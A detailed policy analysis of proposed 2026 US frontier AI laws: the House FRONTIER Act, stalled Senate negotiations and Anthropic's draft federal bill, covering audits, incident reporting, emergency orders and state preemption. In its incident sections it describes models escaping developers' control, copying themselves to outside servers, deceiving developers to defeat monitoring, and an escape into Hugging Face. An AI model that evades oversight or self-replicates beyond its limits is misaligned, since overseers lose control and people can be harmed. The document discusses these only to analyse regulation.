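The frontier provisions imposed duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue and banned state laws about AI development for three years. The ban reached well beyond safety laws. The Washington Examiner reported that, according to Trahan's office, the ban would override a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data. On June 9 Trahan said she was open to changes but that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open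 to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

The bill that she, Obernolte and four colleagues introduced on July 23 was only 74 pages long. It had no whistleblower protections, but it added the suspension power and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run most of the system. The bill does not mention CAISI, although Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would codify the center.

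The sponsors also narrowed the ban on state laws from AI development in general to three subjects connected with catastrophic risk, and they advertised this change widely. They said less about removing the June ban's three-year limit, which left the July ban with no end date.

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to her press release as carried by Targeted News Service. The update would replace the ban with floor preemption, which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the text was still not out. The July bill is therefore still the latest version whose full text is public.

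### Who would have to comply

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total. The definition may also cover a company that fine-tunes a large model someone else released, because the total includes the original training run.

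The bill sorts these developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in the upper tiers also have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; yearly compliance audit; register with the Under Secretary; report on risks from internal use |
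| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

Google, Meta and Microsoft are far above the top thresholds, and OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly exceed them too. But a developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A startup that spent $9 billion on a powerful model but had not yet sold anything would be in the bottom tier and would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor. This seems like a mistake, since a developer without customers can still lose control of a model.

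The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same capabilities from less computing. But if dangerous models became possible at 10^25 operations, only Congress could extend the bill to them.

### Frameworks, audits and verifiers

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone develop or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in share prices would not count as property damage, and harm that built up across thousands of small incidents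 would not meet the definition.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report before or when it released a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, the results of catastrophic risk assessments and the part outsiders played in those assessments. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details, but it would have to explain the redactions and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. If it released a model confidentially for security reasons, it could delay publication as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary first.

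A large developer would also need a frontier AI framework, a document setting out how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and decides whether to use or release a model. The leading companies already publish similar documents, but the bill would require a developer to "comply with" its framework, so breaking a promise in it would violate federal law. The developer would choose its own risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would write within 180 days and review every year.

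An outside auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed its framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The audit would test only compliance, so a developer that followed a weak framework would pass.

Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their frameworks and safety practices were good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. For example, a 1 percent chance of $50 billion in damage is an expected loss of $500 million. An IVO that expected $1 billion in benefits from the model could find this risk acceptable, even if the benefits went to the developer's customers and the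 damage fell on other people.

The IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not suppress a bad report. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do in response, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether this was adequate. The bill does not require the developer to follow the IVO's advice, although the Under Secretary's rules might make some corrections mandatory. Otherwise, a developer that ignored its IVO would mainly face embarrassment, because it would have to publish a redacted version of the report.

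Another weakness is that developers would choose and pay their own IVOs, so a strict one might not be hired again. To counter this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if the models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless the IVO had warned the developer and the developer had failed to act. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only over death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless IVO would therefore mainly risk losing its license.

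The assessments might also start late. The duty begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity to take a client, so it would never begin if no organization qualified.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

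The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. Courts could not block the provisional order in the meantime, except on constitutional grounds. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

This section could also benefit developers, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill might prevent a repeat of the Commerce Department's June 2026 action against Anthropic's models, or officials might give a different reason for the next such order.

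### From an incident to a penalty

The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of "critical safety incident." One is loss of control of a model. For example, a very large developer might discover that a model it uses internally to write software has copied itself to outside servers, and that its engineers cannot shut the copies down. The others are theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

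The company has 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it must report to the Under Secretary by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It has to give the date, explain why the incident is critical and say whether it involved internal use of the model. State attorneys general who have opted in can receive the report too.

At noon on Tuesday, the company learns that the copies are interfering with equipment in several hospitals. This creates an imminent risk of death, so the company must tell a law enforcement agency, such as the police or the FBI, within 24 hours. That deadline is noon on Wednesday, most of a day before its report to the Under Secretary is due.

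Suppose it does so, but its lawyers argue about the other report and file it ten days late. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so the company could owe up to $10 million. The U.S. Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, would have to sue, because the Under Secretary could not impose the fine directly. The court could set a lower amount. If the federal government sued over the same violation, any state lawsuit would have to wait.

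For such a company, $10 million is a small amount, equal to 0.2 percent of the $5 billion in revenue needed to reach the top tier.

The bill sets no penalty for losing control of the model. But if the company's framework had promised to keep the model off systems connected to the internet, and the company had broken that promise for 30 days, the penalties could add up to $30 million. Injured patients could also sue under ordinary state law, which the bill leaves in place.

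The company's IVO would meanwhile have to reconsider its last assessment. If it concluded that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report. If it thought the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for instance because more than 50 patients were in danger, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the company to stop using the model. A developer in the bottom tier would face the same reporting deadlines and penalties, but it would have no framework to violate and no IVO to report problems.

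The bill would probably cover an escape like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July. The only testing behavior it excludes is deception that an evaluation was designed to provoke, while the draft AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing in general. In the announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, cited an escape from a developer's test environment that week as exactly the sort of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

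### The ban on "new substantive obligations"

Section 9(b) would bar state and local governments from adopting or enforcing a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" regarding the disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification related to those risks, or the reporting of safety incidents.

The bill does not define "new". The word could refer to obligations that states create after the federal law takes effect, in which case existing state laws would remain in force. But this reading fits badly with the ban on enforcing such laws, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at existing statutes in California, New York and Illinois. "New" could also mean additional to the federal duties. A state could then copy the 72-hour deadline into its own law and enforce it, but could not shorten it to 48 hours.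 "Substantive" is similarly unclear and might leave states free to make procedural demands, such as requiring a copy of the federal report. Courts would have to settle these questions, probably after the companies had stopped complying with the state laws.

The clause protects more companies than the bill regulates. It applies to anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, including companies whose models are trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. This may not matter for risk disclosure and audits, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models. But the reporting part covers any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". If thieves stole a dangerous biology model trained with 10^25 operations, a state could not require its developer to report the theft, and the federal law would not.

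The FRONTIER Act would remove states' powers before the federal government gained its own. Section 9 would take effect on enactment, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up incident reporting, and developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks. For up to six months after enactment, a developer might have no duty under state or federal frontier AI law to report a serious incident. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) asked the sponsors to fix this.

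States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own agencies and enforce laws that do not target AI developers. A state law protecting employees who report dangers would probably survive too, since whistleblowing is not one of the three areas.

### Who opposed the June draft

On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the draft's preemption clause. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). State senators Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort. Moore's office argued in *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) that the clause would broadly eliminate states' ability to regulate the development of any AI model.

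Members of Congress from both parties objected too. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the plan. The opponents included people who wanted stronger AI rules and conservatives who wanted to protect states' authority.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Charlie Bullock works, considered the draft the best federal framework yet but harmful as written. The draft's main duties fell on a few rich companies, while its ban on state laws covered the development of AI models generally. For three years, states would have been unable to regulate many developers that the federal rules did not reach. If the draft removed more rules than it added, it could leave people less protected even with the best audit requirements yet proposed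 in Congress.

### The sponsors' case and the July coalition

The sponsors argued that the July bill would protect the public without burdening small companies or creating different rules in each state. Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that it spared startups, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferred uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork".

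Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, described AI risk as "a four-alarm fire", admitted that the bill was not perfect and said the country needed one that could pass this Congress. Trahan had also argued in a Boston Globe op-ed, quoted in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Why Congress Must Lead on AI Standards*, that every day without a federal standard put Americans at greater risk.

Subramanyam's argument is the strongest of these. If Republicans will not accept federal duties without preemption, a bill without it may fail, leaving most states with no frontier AI law. But the states that have acted are large and important to developers, so their rules already influence what companies do elsewhere. Giving up those rules would be a loss even for people in states with no such law.

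On July 28 Rep. Lori Trahan's office published praise for the bill from people at nine organizations. Several of them liked it much better than the June draft but still wanted changes.

| Organization | What it praised | What it wanted changed |
|---|---|---|
| LawAI | "By far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" | Some flaws, which Bullock did not specify |
| Fathom | A competitive market of independent verifiers | Nothing |
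| Alliance for a Better Future | Safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers | Nothing |
| Secure AI Now | The strongest federal frontier bill so far | Called it imperfect, without details |
| AVERI | Narrower preemption and strong audits | Keep state laws until federal replacements are ready; clarify the audit provisions |
| Encode AI | "Meaningfully better" than the June draft | Important issues, not specified |
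| Carnegie Endowment | Outside evaluation as a way to see inside the companies | Nothing |
| Foundation for American Innovation | "A coherent federal standard" for a handful of companies | Nothing |
| Canary Institute for AI Policy | The speed and quality of the revision | Nothing in the release; its founder criticized the bill elsewhere |

Fathom called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification of frontier AI. Fathom and AVERI both promote such verification, so they had a reason to like a bill that would require it. Their judgment may still be right, but the praise from groups without that interest is more informative.

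Public Knowledge changed its position more than any of the nine is known to have. It opposed the June draft because the preemption clause would have stopped states from passing even light transparency rules, and it backed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. This is evidence that the sponsors won support by making specific changes to the text. The group might withdraw its endorsement if a later version widened the clause again.

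In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the bill's preemption language and its lack of any channel for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* is more precise about whistleblowing, noting that any member of the public could use the bill's confidential channel to report an incident. An employee could therefore tell the government about one, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it.

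Bullock warned in July that passing the bill would be "a pretty heavy lift". Even among the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer, none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### What OpenAI supported

On September 15, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told a roundtable of lawmakers in Washington that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News reported that the company backed the bill's requirement for independent audits of the largest developers' models. OpenAI had previously backed state AI legislation, but never a federal mandate for outside assessment.

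It is somewhat unclear which audits OpenAI meant in its statement. The yearly compliance audit would check whether OpenAI had kept its promises, and the IVO would decide whether those promises were good enough. The statement describes the rule as one for "the largest AI companies", which fits the IVO requirement slightly better, but "audit" is the bill's word for the compliance check. A company could easily accept the compliance audit and object to the IVO, which would have access to unredacted records and could refer a model to the Secretary for suspension. Supporting audits also doesn't commit OpenAI to supporting the emergency orders or the penalties.

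Even so, the statement was a large change from March 2025, when OpenAI wanted cooperation with the government to stay voluntary. By September 2026, the company was willing to let at least part of that cooperation become mandatory.

The positions that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft took on state laws in 2025 give some indication of how they might have seen the July bill. Google would get much of the preemption it wanted, but in exchange for terms it had not proposed. For Meta and Microsoft, the bill would be less favorable than the moratorium they reportedly lobbied for. The bill contains the federal transparency standard that Anthropic had made a condition, but the company's own draft federal bill is better evidence of what it wants.

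All of this is inferred from the developers' responses to other proposals, so it should not be recorded as support for or opposition to H.R. 9925.

### Trading audits for preemption

The July bill is essentially a trade in which developers accept audits, incident reports and the possibility of an emergency shutdown, and states stop making their own rules on the same subjects. Democrats who had opposed preemption get the first binding federal rules for frontier models, and Republicans who want one national standard get most of it.

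Besides paying audit fees, developers would give an IVO access to material they now keep secret, and the IVO's criticisms would become partly public. Developers would also create a record that plaintiffs and regulators could try to use after an accident. But they would save the cost of writing separate frameworks and reports for California, New York, Illinois and any state that followed. That saving is probably modest while the state laws resemble each other, but it would grow if they began to conflict.

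Preemption would benefit developers most after a disaster. State legislatures can often act faster than Congress, and one large state could within months pass rules much stricter than anything in H.R. 9925. The July text would prevent states from doing so on transparency, audits or incident reporting. The Under Secretary could tighten the minimum requirements for frameworks, but any bigger change would have to pass Congress. A developer that expected public anger over AI to grow might well accept audits now to be protected from stricter state rules later.

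The trade is also uneven because the limits on states would remain even if a future administration licensed few IVOs, wrote weak rules or rarely sued. A state attorney general who had opted in could sue over violations of the federal duties but could not add new ones. Supporters of the bill therefore have to trust future leaders of the Commerce Department as well as the bill's text.

### After the November revision

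Under floor preemption, developers would save some paperwork in states with weaker laws, but they would still have to follow the strictest state's law and would have no protection from a new state law after a disaster. If they had accepted audits mainly to block state laws, they would face the same audits and get very little in return.

Some difficult questions will depend on the unreleased text, such as how courts would treat a state law that requires faster incident reports than the federal law but weaker audits. If courts compared the two laws as a whole, they would have to decide which was "more protective." If they compared them rule by rule, the state's reporting deadline would survive but its audit rules would not.

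The revision addresses the state legislators' main complaint and part of ARI's. It should also please AVERI, since a state law stricter than the federal one could stay in force during the transition. It is less likely to please the Foundation for American Innovation, which praised the July bill for creating a coherent federal standard, or Peters, who wanted to avoid a patchwork. In July, Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard," which the new version would not provide.

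A short search found no supporter of the July bill who had restated that support since November 19, but it was too limited to show that none had. OpenAI's current position would be the most revealing. If it still backed the audits when stricter state laws could remain in force, that would be good evidence that it thought audits worthwhile in themselves. If it withdrew its support or went quiet, it had probably accepted the audits to get preemption. Its September statement is consistent with either explanation, because the bill then contained both audits and preemption.

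Obernolte's position matters just as much. Trahan's press release called the revision "her updated" bill, which may just be ordinary press office wording, but with a floor, Obernolte loses much of what he had sought from the deal. He may also soon have less bargaining power. Broadband Breakfast expects a Democratic House majority in the next Congress, and Axios reported in June that if Democrats won the House, their own AI framework would probably replace the bipartisan bill as the main vehicle for legislation. With that majority, Trahan would need fewer Republican votes in the House to pass a bill with a floor, though she would still need some in the Senate.

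## The Senate Commerce Committee talks

The FRONTIER Act would also have to pass the Senate, where three senators spent part of 2026 negotiating their own frontier AI bill. They were Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, the senior Democrat in the talks. They do not appear to have released a draft, so no company could endorse specific text. Most of the reported details come from anonymous aides and lobbyists.

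### How the talks stalled

In March, Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, said she was "committed" to developing a federal standard. A news columnist called this the first credible sign that the two parties could negotiate one (*AI & Tech Brief*, 2026, reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu). But Klobuchar, not Cantwell, ended up negotiating with the Republicans. Klobuchar and Thune had worked on an earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability, which got through committee in the previous Congress. Aides said the new bill built on it (Mollenkamp and Behrmann, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

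Cruz cancelled a markup scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Time was also short, as the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year on July 21, according to Duball (2026) in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

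By September the bill was gaining momentum, and sources told Semafor that the senators might introduce it within a week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). They also said that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

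The optimism lasted about a day, until September 11, when Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Thune said on September 15 that he was unsure whether it would get "any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not see a solution ready for a vote. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup "would have to be during a lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

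About four of those weeks remain. A search of news from November 1 onward found no later report on the talks and no introduced text, so the talks have probably not recovered. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had said in mid-September that an AI bill would be "impossible" before the election and probably during the lame duck too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

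Anthropic may have held up the bill too. Unnamed sources told Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill but disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. According to the summary in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of its systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power". The summary is undated, so the hold-up could have come before or after the September standstill.

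Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the election, so Cruz will lose the chair in January and Cantwell is in line to take it. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, has promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). Another proposal would create a select committee on AI (Bangor Daily News, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Democrats who expect to write the bill themselves next year have little reason to accept Cruz's terms in December, although they will still need some Republican votes and the President's signature.

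### What the bill would have done

The fullest accounts come from two Reuters stories. The first, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), reported that the bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most capable models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

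Three days later, a Senate aide and a lobbyist added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

All of these terms come from unnamed sources, who said that the senators were still negotiating them. The senators confirmed much less. Cruz wrote on X that the three were working to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar said that an agreement would have to require developers "to work with government experts to verify and test models". In their quoted statements, neither mentioned a duty of care or a power to block releases. Cruz later said that a federal standard would need to deal with the "burgeoning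 patchwork of state laws", which fits the reports about preemption. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), he also wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, which could mean outside evaluators or courts.

Cruz described a narrower bill than the FRONTIER Act, which also covers cyberattacks and loss of control. A bill limited to biological and nuclear threats would not have applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It might also have preempted state laws only on those threats, leaving states free to regulate loss of control, but the sources gave only a few examples of the risks it would cover.

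Critics complained that the talks could let the industry police itself, even though the bill would let the government block a model. They were probably worried about the word "reasonable". Developers would have to meet any detailed safety standards the government wrote, but without such standards, each developer could write its own safety plan and offer it as proof of reasonable care. The secretary would also have had the power to ask for proof but, as far as the reports show, no obligation to do so. Trump said in September that existing powers were sufficient, and a secretary serving a president with that view might never ask.

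### The September 16 letter

Twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune and Schumer on September 16 with what they called the minimum for any federal framework. The signatories of the letter, which ARI (2026) published, ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies. They made three main demands:

- The government, not AI companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
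- Audits of AI models should be mandatory, and independent auditors should carry them out.
- Federal law should be a floor, so that states could add stricter rules.

The signatories also wanted more examination of models before companies use them internally, not just before public release. They asked Congress to consider whistleblower protections and further rules on children's chatbots, but didn't include either in the minimum.

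Some of the signatories may have been willing to settle for less. Public Knowledge had endorsed the July FRONTIER Act and Encode AI had praised it, even though it would have stopped states from adding stricter rules on audits and incident reports. The summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts, both cited in the letter, may have hardened their views, or the letter may have been an opening demand. Representative Trahan's November revision moved toward their position on state laws.

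News coverage of the talks contains no reply to the letter, either from the three negotiators or from any AI company, though it may have missed one.

Cantwell's own framework, released on October 7, would meet the first two demands almost completely. NIST would set the standards, and both the government and outside groups would test models on a "continuous" basis. A committee aide said national security experts might test whether a model could help design a biological weapon, while outside testers might be better at detecting whether AI agents deceive their operators. The framework is a considerable change from the bill Cantwell cosponsored earlier in the year, under which CAISI would develop voluntary standards. But it is a set of principles with no legislative text.

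| Question | Senate talks, as reported in September | Coalition letter | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards? | Unclear; developers would owe a duty of care | The government | NIST |
| Who checks compliance? | Government auditors, if the commerce secretary sends them | Independent auditors, in every case | Independent auditors, with government and outside testing |
| What happens to an unsafe model? | The government could block its release, subject to a court challenge | No specific power requested | Undecided; civil or criminal penalties possible |
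| What happens to state laws? | States could not enforce laws on certain risks | Stricter state laws survive | Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak |

### The companies' positions

*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the "most supportive" of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical and feared self-policing. The story was published on September 14, just after several AI chief executives had called for regulation.

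"Most supportive" is the reporters' comparison, not a statement by OpenAI, and it leaves unclear which terms the company liked. Sam Altman met Cruz on July 29, but what they discussed is not public. On September 15, the day after Gold and Wu published their story, Chris Lehane supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, so OpenAI apparently liked at least parts of two quite different bills. Both would have overridden some state laws, which OpenAI had wanted since 2025, but both would also have let the government stop a model. OpenAI's support could therefore mean it accepted strict oversight, or that it wanted preemption and expected the oversight to be light.

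Google, Meta and Microsoft are nearly absent from the coverage. Reuters named Google among the companies with the most advanced models, the kind the bill would cover, but quoted no position from it. None of the articles quotes Meta or Microsoft on the talks. The companies may have made statements that these articles leave out, so the lack of quotes is very weak evidence of any position, including neutrality.

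Anthropic reportedly objected that the bill would give the Commerce Department too much continuing power, and was also among those worried that companies would police themselves. These complaints are compatible if Anthropic wanted the law itself to set firm duties and require public disclosure, leaving less to officials' judgment. It had good reason to distrust that judgment after the department's action against its models in June. It probably did not object to every power to block a model, since the draft bill it later circulated would let a court do so. The two complaints may also have been about different drafts of the senators' bill.

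Anthropic also had little to lose by waiting. It had backed successively stronger state bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and was the first major AI company to endorse Illinois's SB-315, as Lau and colleagues reported. If the Senate talks failed, those state laws would stay in force. OpenAI wanted states to align around a common baseline, so it had more to gain from a federal bill that overrode some of their rules.

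### Did Anthropic stop the bill?

If the Punchbowl account is right, the senators thought it worth delaying a nearly finished bill to deal with one company's objections. The talks look like bargaining. Anthropic asked for a limit on the government's powers and for a requirement that it and its competitors publicly disclose risks. A company that only wanted to kill the bill would have had little reason to ask for the disclosures.

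However, anyone in the talks who wanted to excuse the delay or make Anthropic look obstructive had a motive to blame the company, which weakens the account. The administration had clashed with Anthropic earlier in the year, and rival companies had their own lobbyists.

The September talks are some evidence that Anthropic did not have a veto over the bill. Anthropic was skeptical, yet the senators kept working on a bill that would let the government block models. When the talks stalled that month, Cruz blamed the parties' failure to agree and, in his quoted remarks, did not mention any company. Anthropic could have blocked the bill only through Klobuchar or other Democrats, who might have refused to support a bill that a leading safety-minded developer called too weak. But Democrats had their own reasons for wanting a stronger bill, and Cantwell had publicly argued for government testing.

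The bill also faced obstacles unrelated to Anthropic. Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could "self-regulate". Lawmakers disagreed even within their own parties, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (2026). If Anthropic had dropped every objection, the senators might have introduced their bill, but it would still have needed 60 votes in the Senate, time in the House and the signature of Trump, who saw no need for it.

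Most likely, Anthropic's objections caused some delay, but disagreement among senators would have stopped the bill anyway. The date of the hold-up is uncertain, but it makes little difference to this conclusion. If the hold-up came before September, the senators kept negotiating despite Anthropic's skepticism. If it came after the standstill, the talks had already stalled because the two parties could not agree.

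## Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a policy paper on what governments should require of frontier developers. The company's staff later turned the paper into a draft bill and showed it confidentially to a few congressional offices. Politico published the text on October 16. The draft sets out Anthropic's terms in far more detail than the company's testimony or its reported objections in the Senate talks do.

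### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. The spending criterion means the rules would also cover startups that spend billions on AI research but have no revenue, which the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier.

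Developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, test the developer's most capable models, and publish any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.

Anthropic worried that developers would shop around for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes were high. It also suggested exploring licenses for evaluators and a common industry fund so that no evaluator would depend on one developer's money.

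The Framework is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on incident reporting. It would give developers 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, and would count loss of control only if it caused death or injury. OpenAI's models escaped in July without hurting anyone, so under the Framework, OpenAI might have had to report the escape only if the models had also deceived the company to get around its controls.

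Anthropic offered several options for blocking dangerous models. An agency could act if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could impose the remedy itself or ask a court to do so. In an emergency, it might get a provisional order, which would lapse unless a court upheld it.

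Anthropic also said that Congress should preempt state laws only with a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework", and only on the subjects the federal law covered. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary published with the paper, called for a blocking power stronger than anything in current law or in the proposals then before Congress.

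### What the draft would do

Politico cited three people who knew about Anthropic's lobbying for the draft. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed the draft was real and said it represented the Framework's proposals, calling them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Commerce could not block the model on its own. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc,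 2026) explained that the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own case.

The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

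The numbers come from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. SB 53 uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for and disclose, but does not let officials block a model. Anthropic's draft would use the same numbers to decide whether the government could stop a release, and would also require the danger to be imminent. Politico's list of causes is shorter than California's, which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

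The FRONTIER Act borrows the same numbers, and its emergency orders also require an imminent risk. The two bills therefore set a similar threshold for how dangerous a model must be, and differ mainly in who decides whether a model has reached it.

### A hypothetical model

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on a Friday. In the third week of a six-week assessment, the evaluator it hired finds that the model can guide someone with modest laboratory training through making a deadly virus. A simple trick gets around the safeguards. The evaluator thinks an attack could kill thousands of people.

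1. **The threshold.** Thousands of deaths is well above 50, and a biological weapon is a listed cause. The developer's best argument is that the risk is not imminent, because nobody is known to be planning an attack and making the virus would take months. If the model had instead been good at designing nerve gas, the danger could have been just as great, but the cause would not be on the list.
2. **The report.** The evaluator completes its assessment at noon on Monday, so it must report to Commerce by noon on Thursday. Since the 72 hours run from the end of the assessment, it did not have to report the discovery three weeks earlier.
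3. **The petition.** If the report arrives at the deadline, Commerce has less than a day before the release to prepare its own case. It can use the evaluator's findings as evidence, but the court would not have to defer to them.
4. **The ruling.** The judge decides every question afresh and considers how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. If this one wants more time, the developer can release the model on Friday. A later order could shut down an online service but could not recall copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

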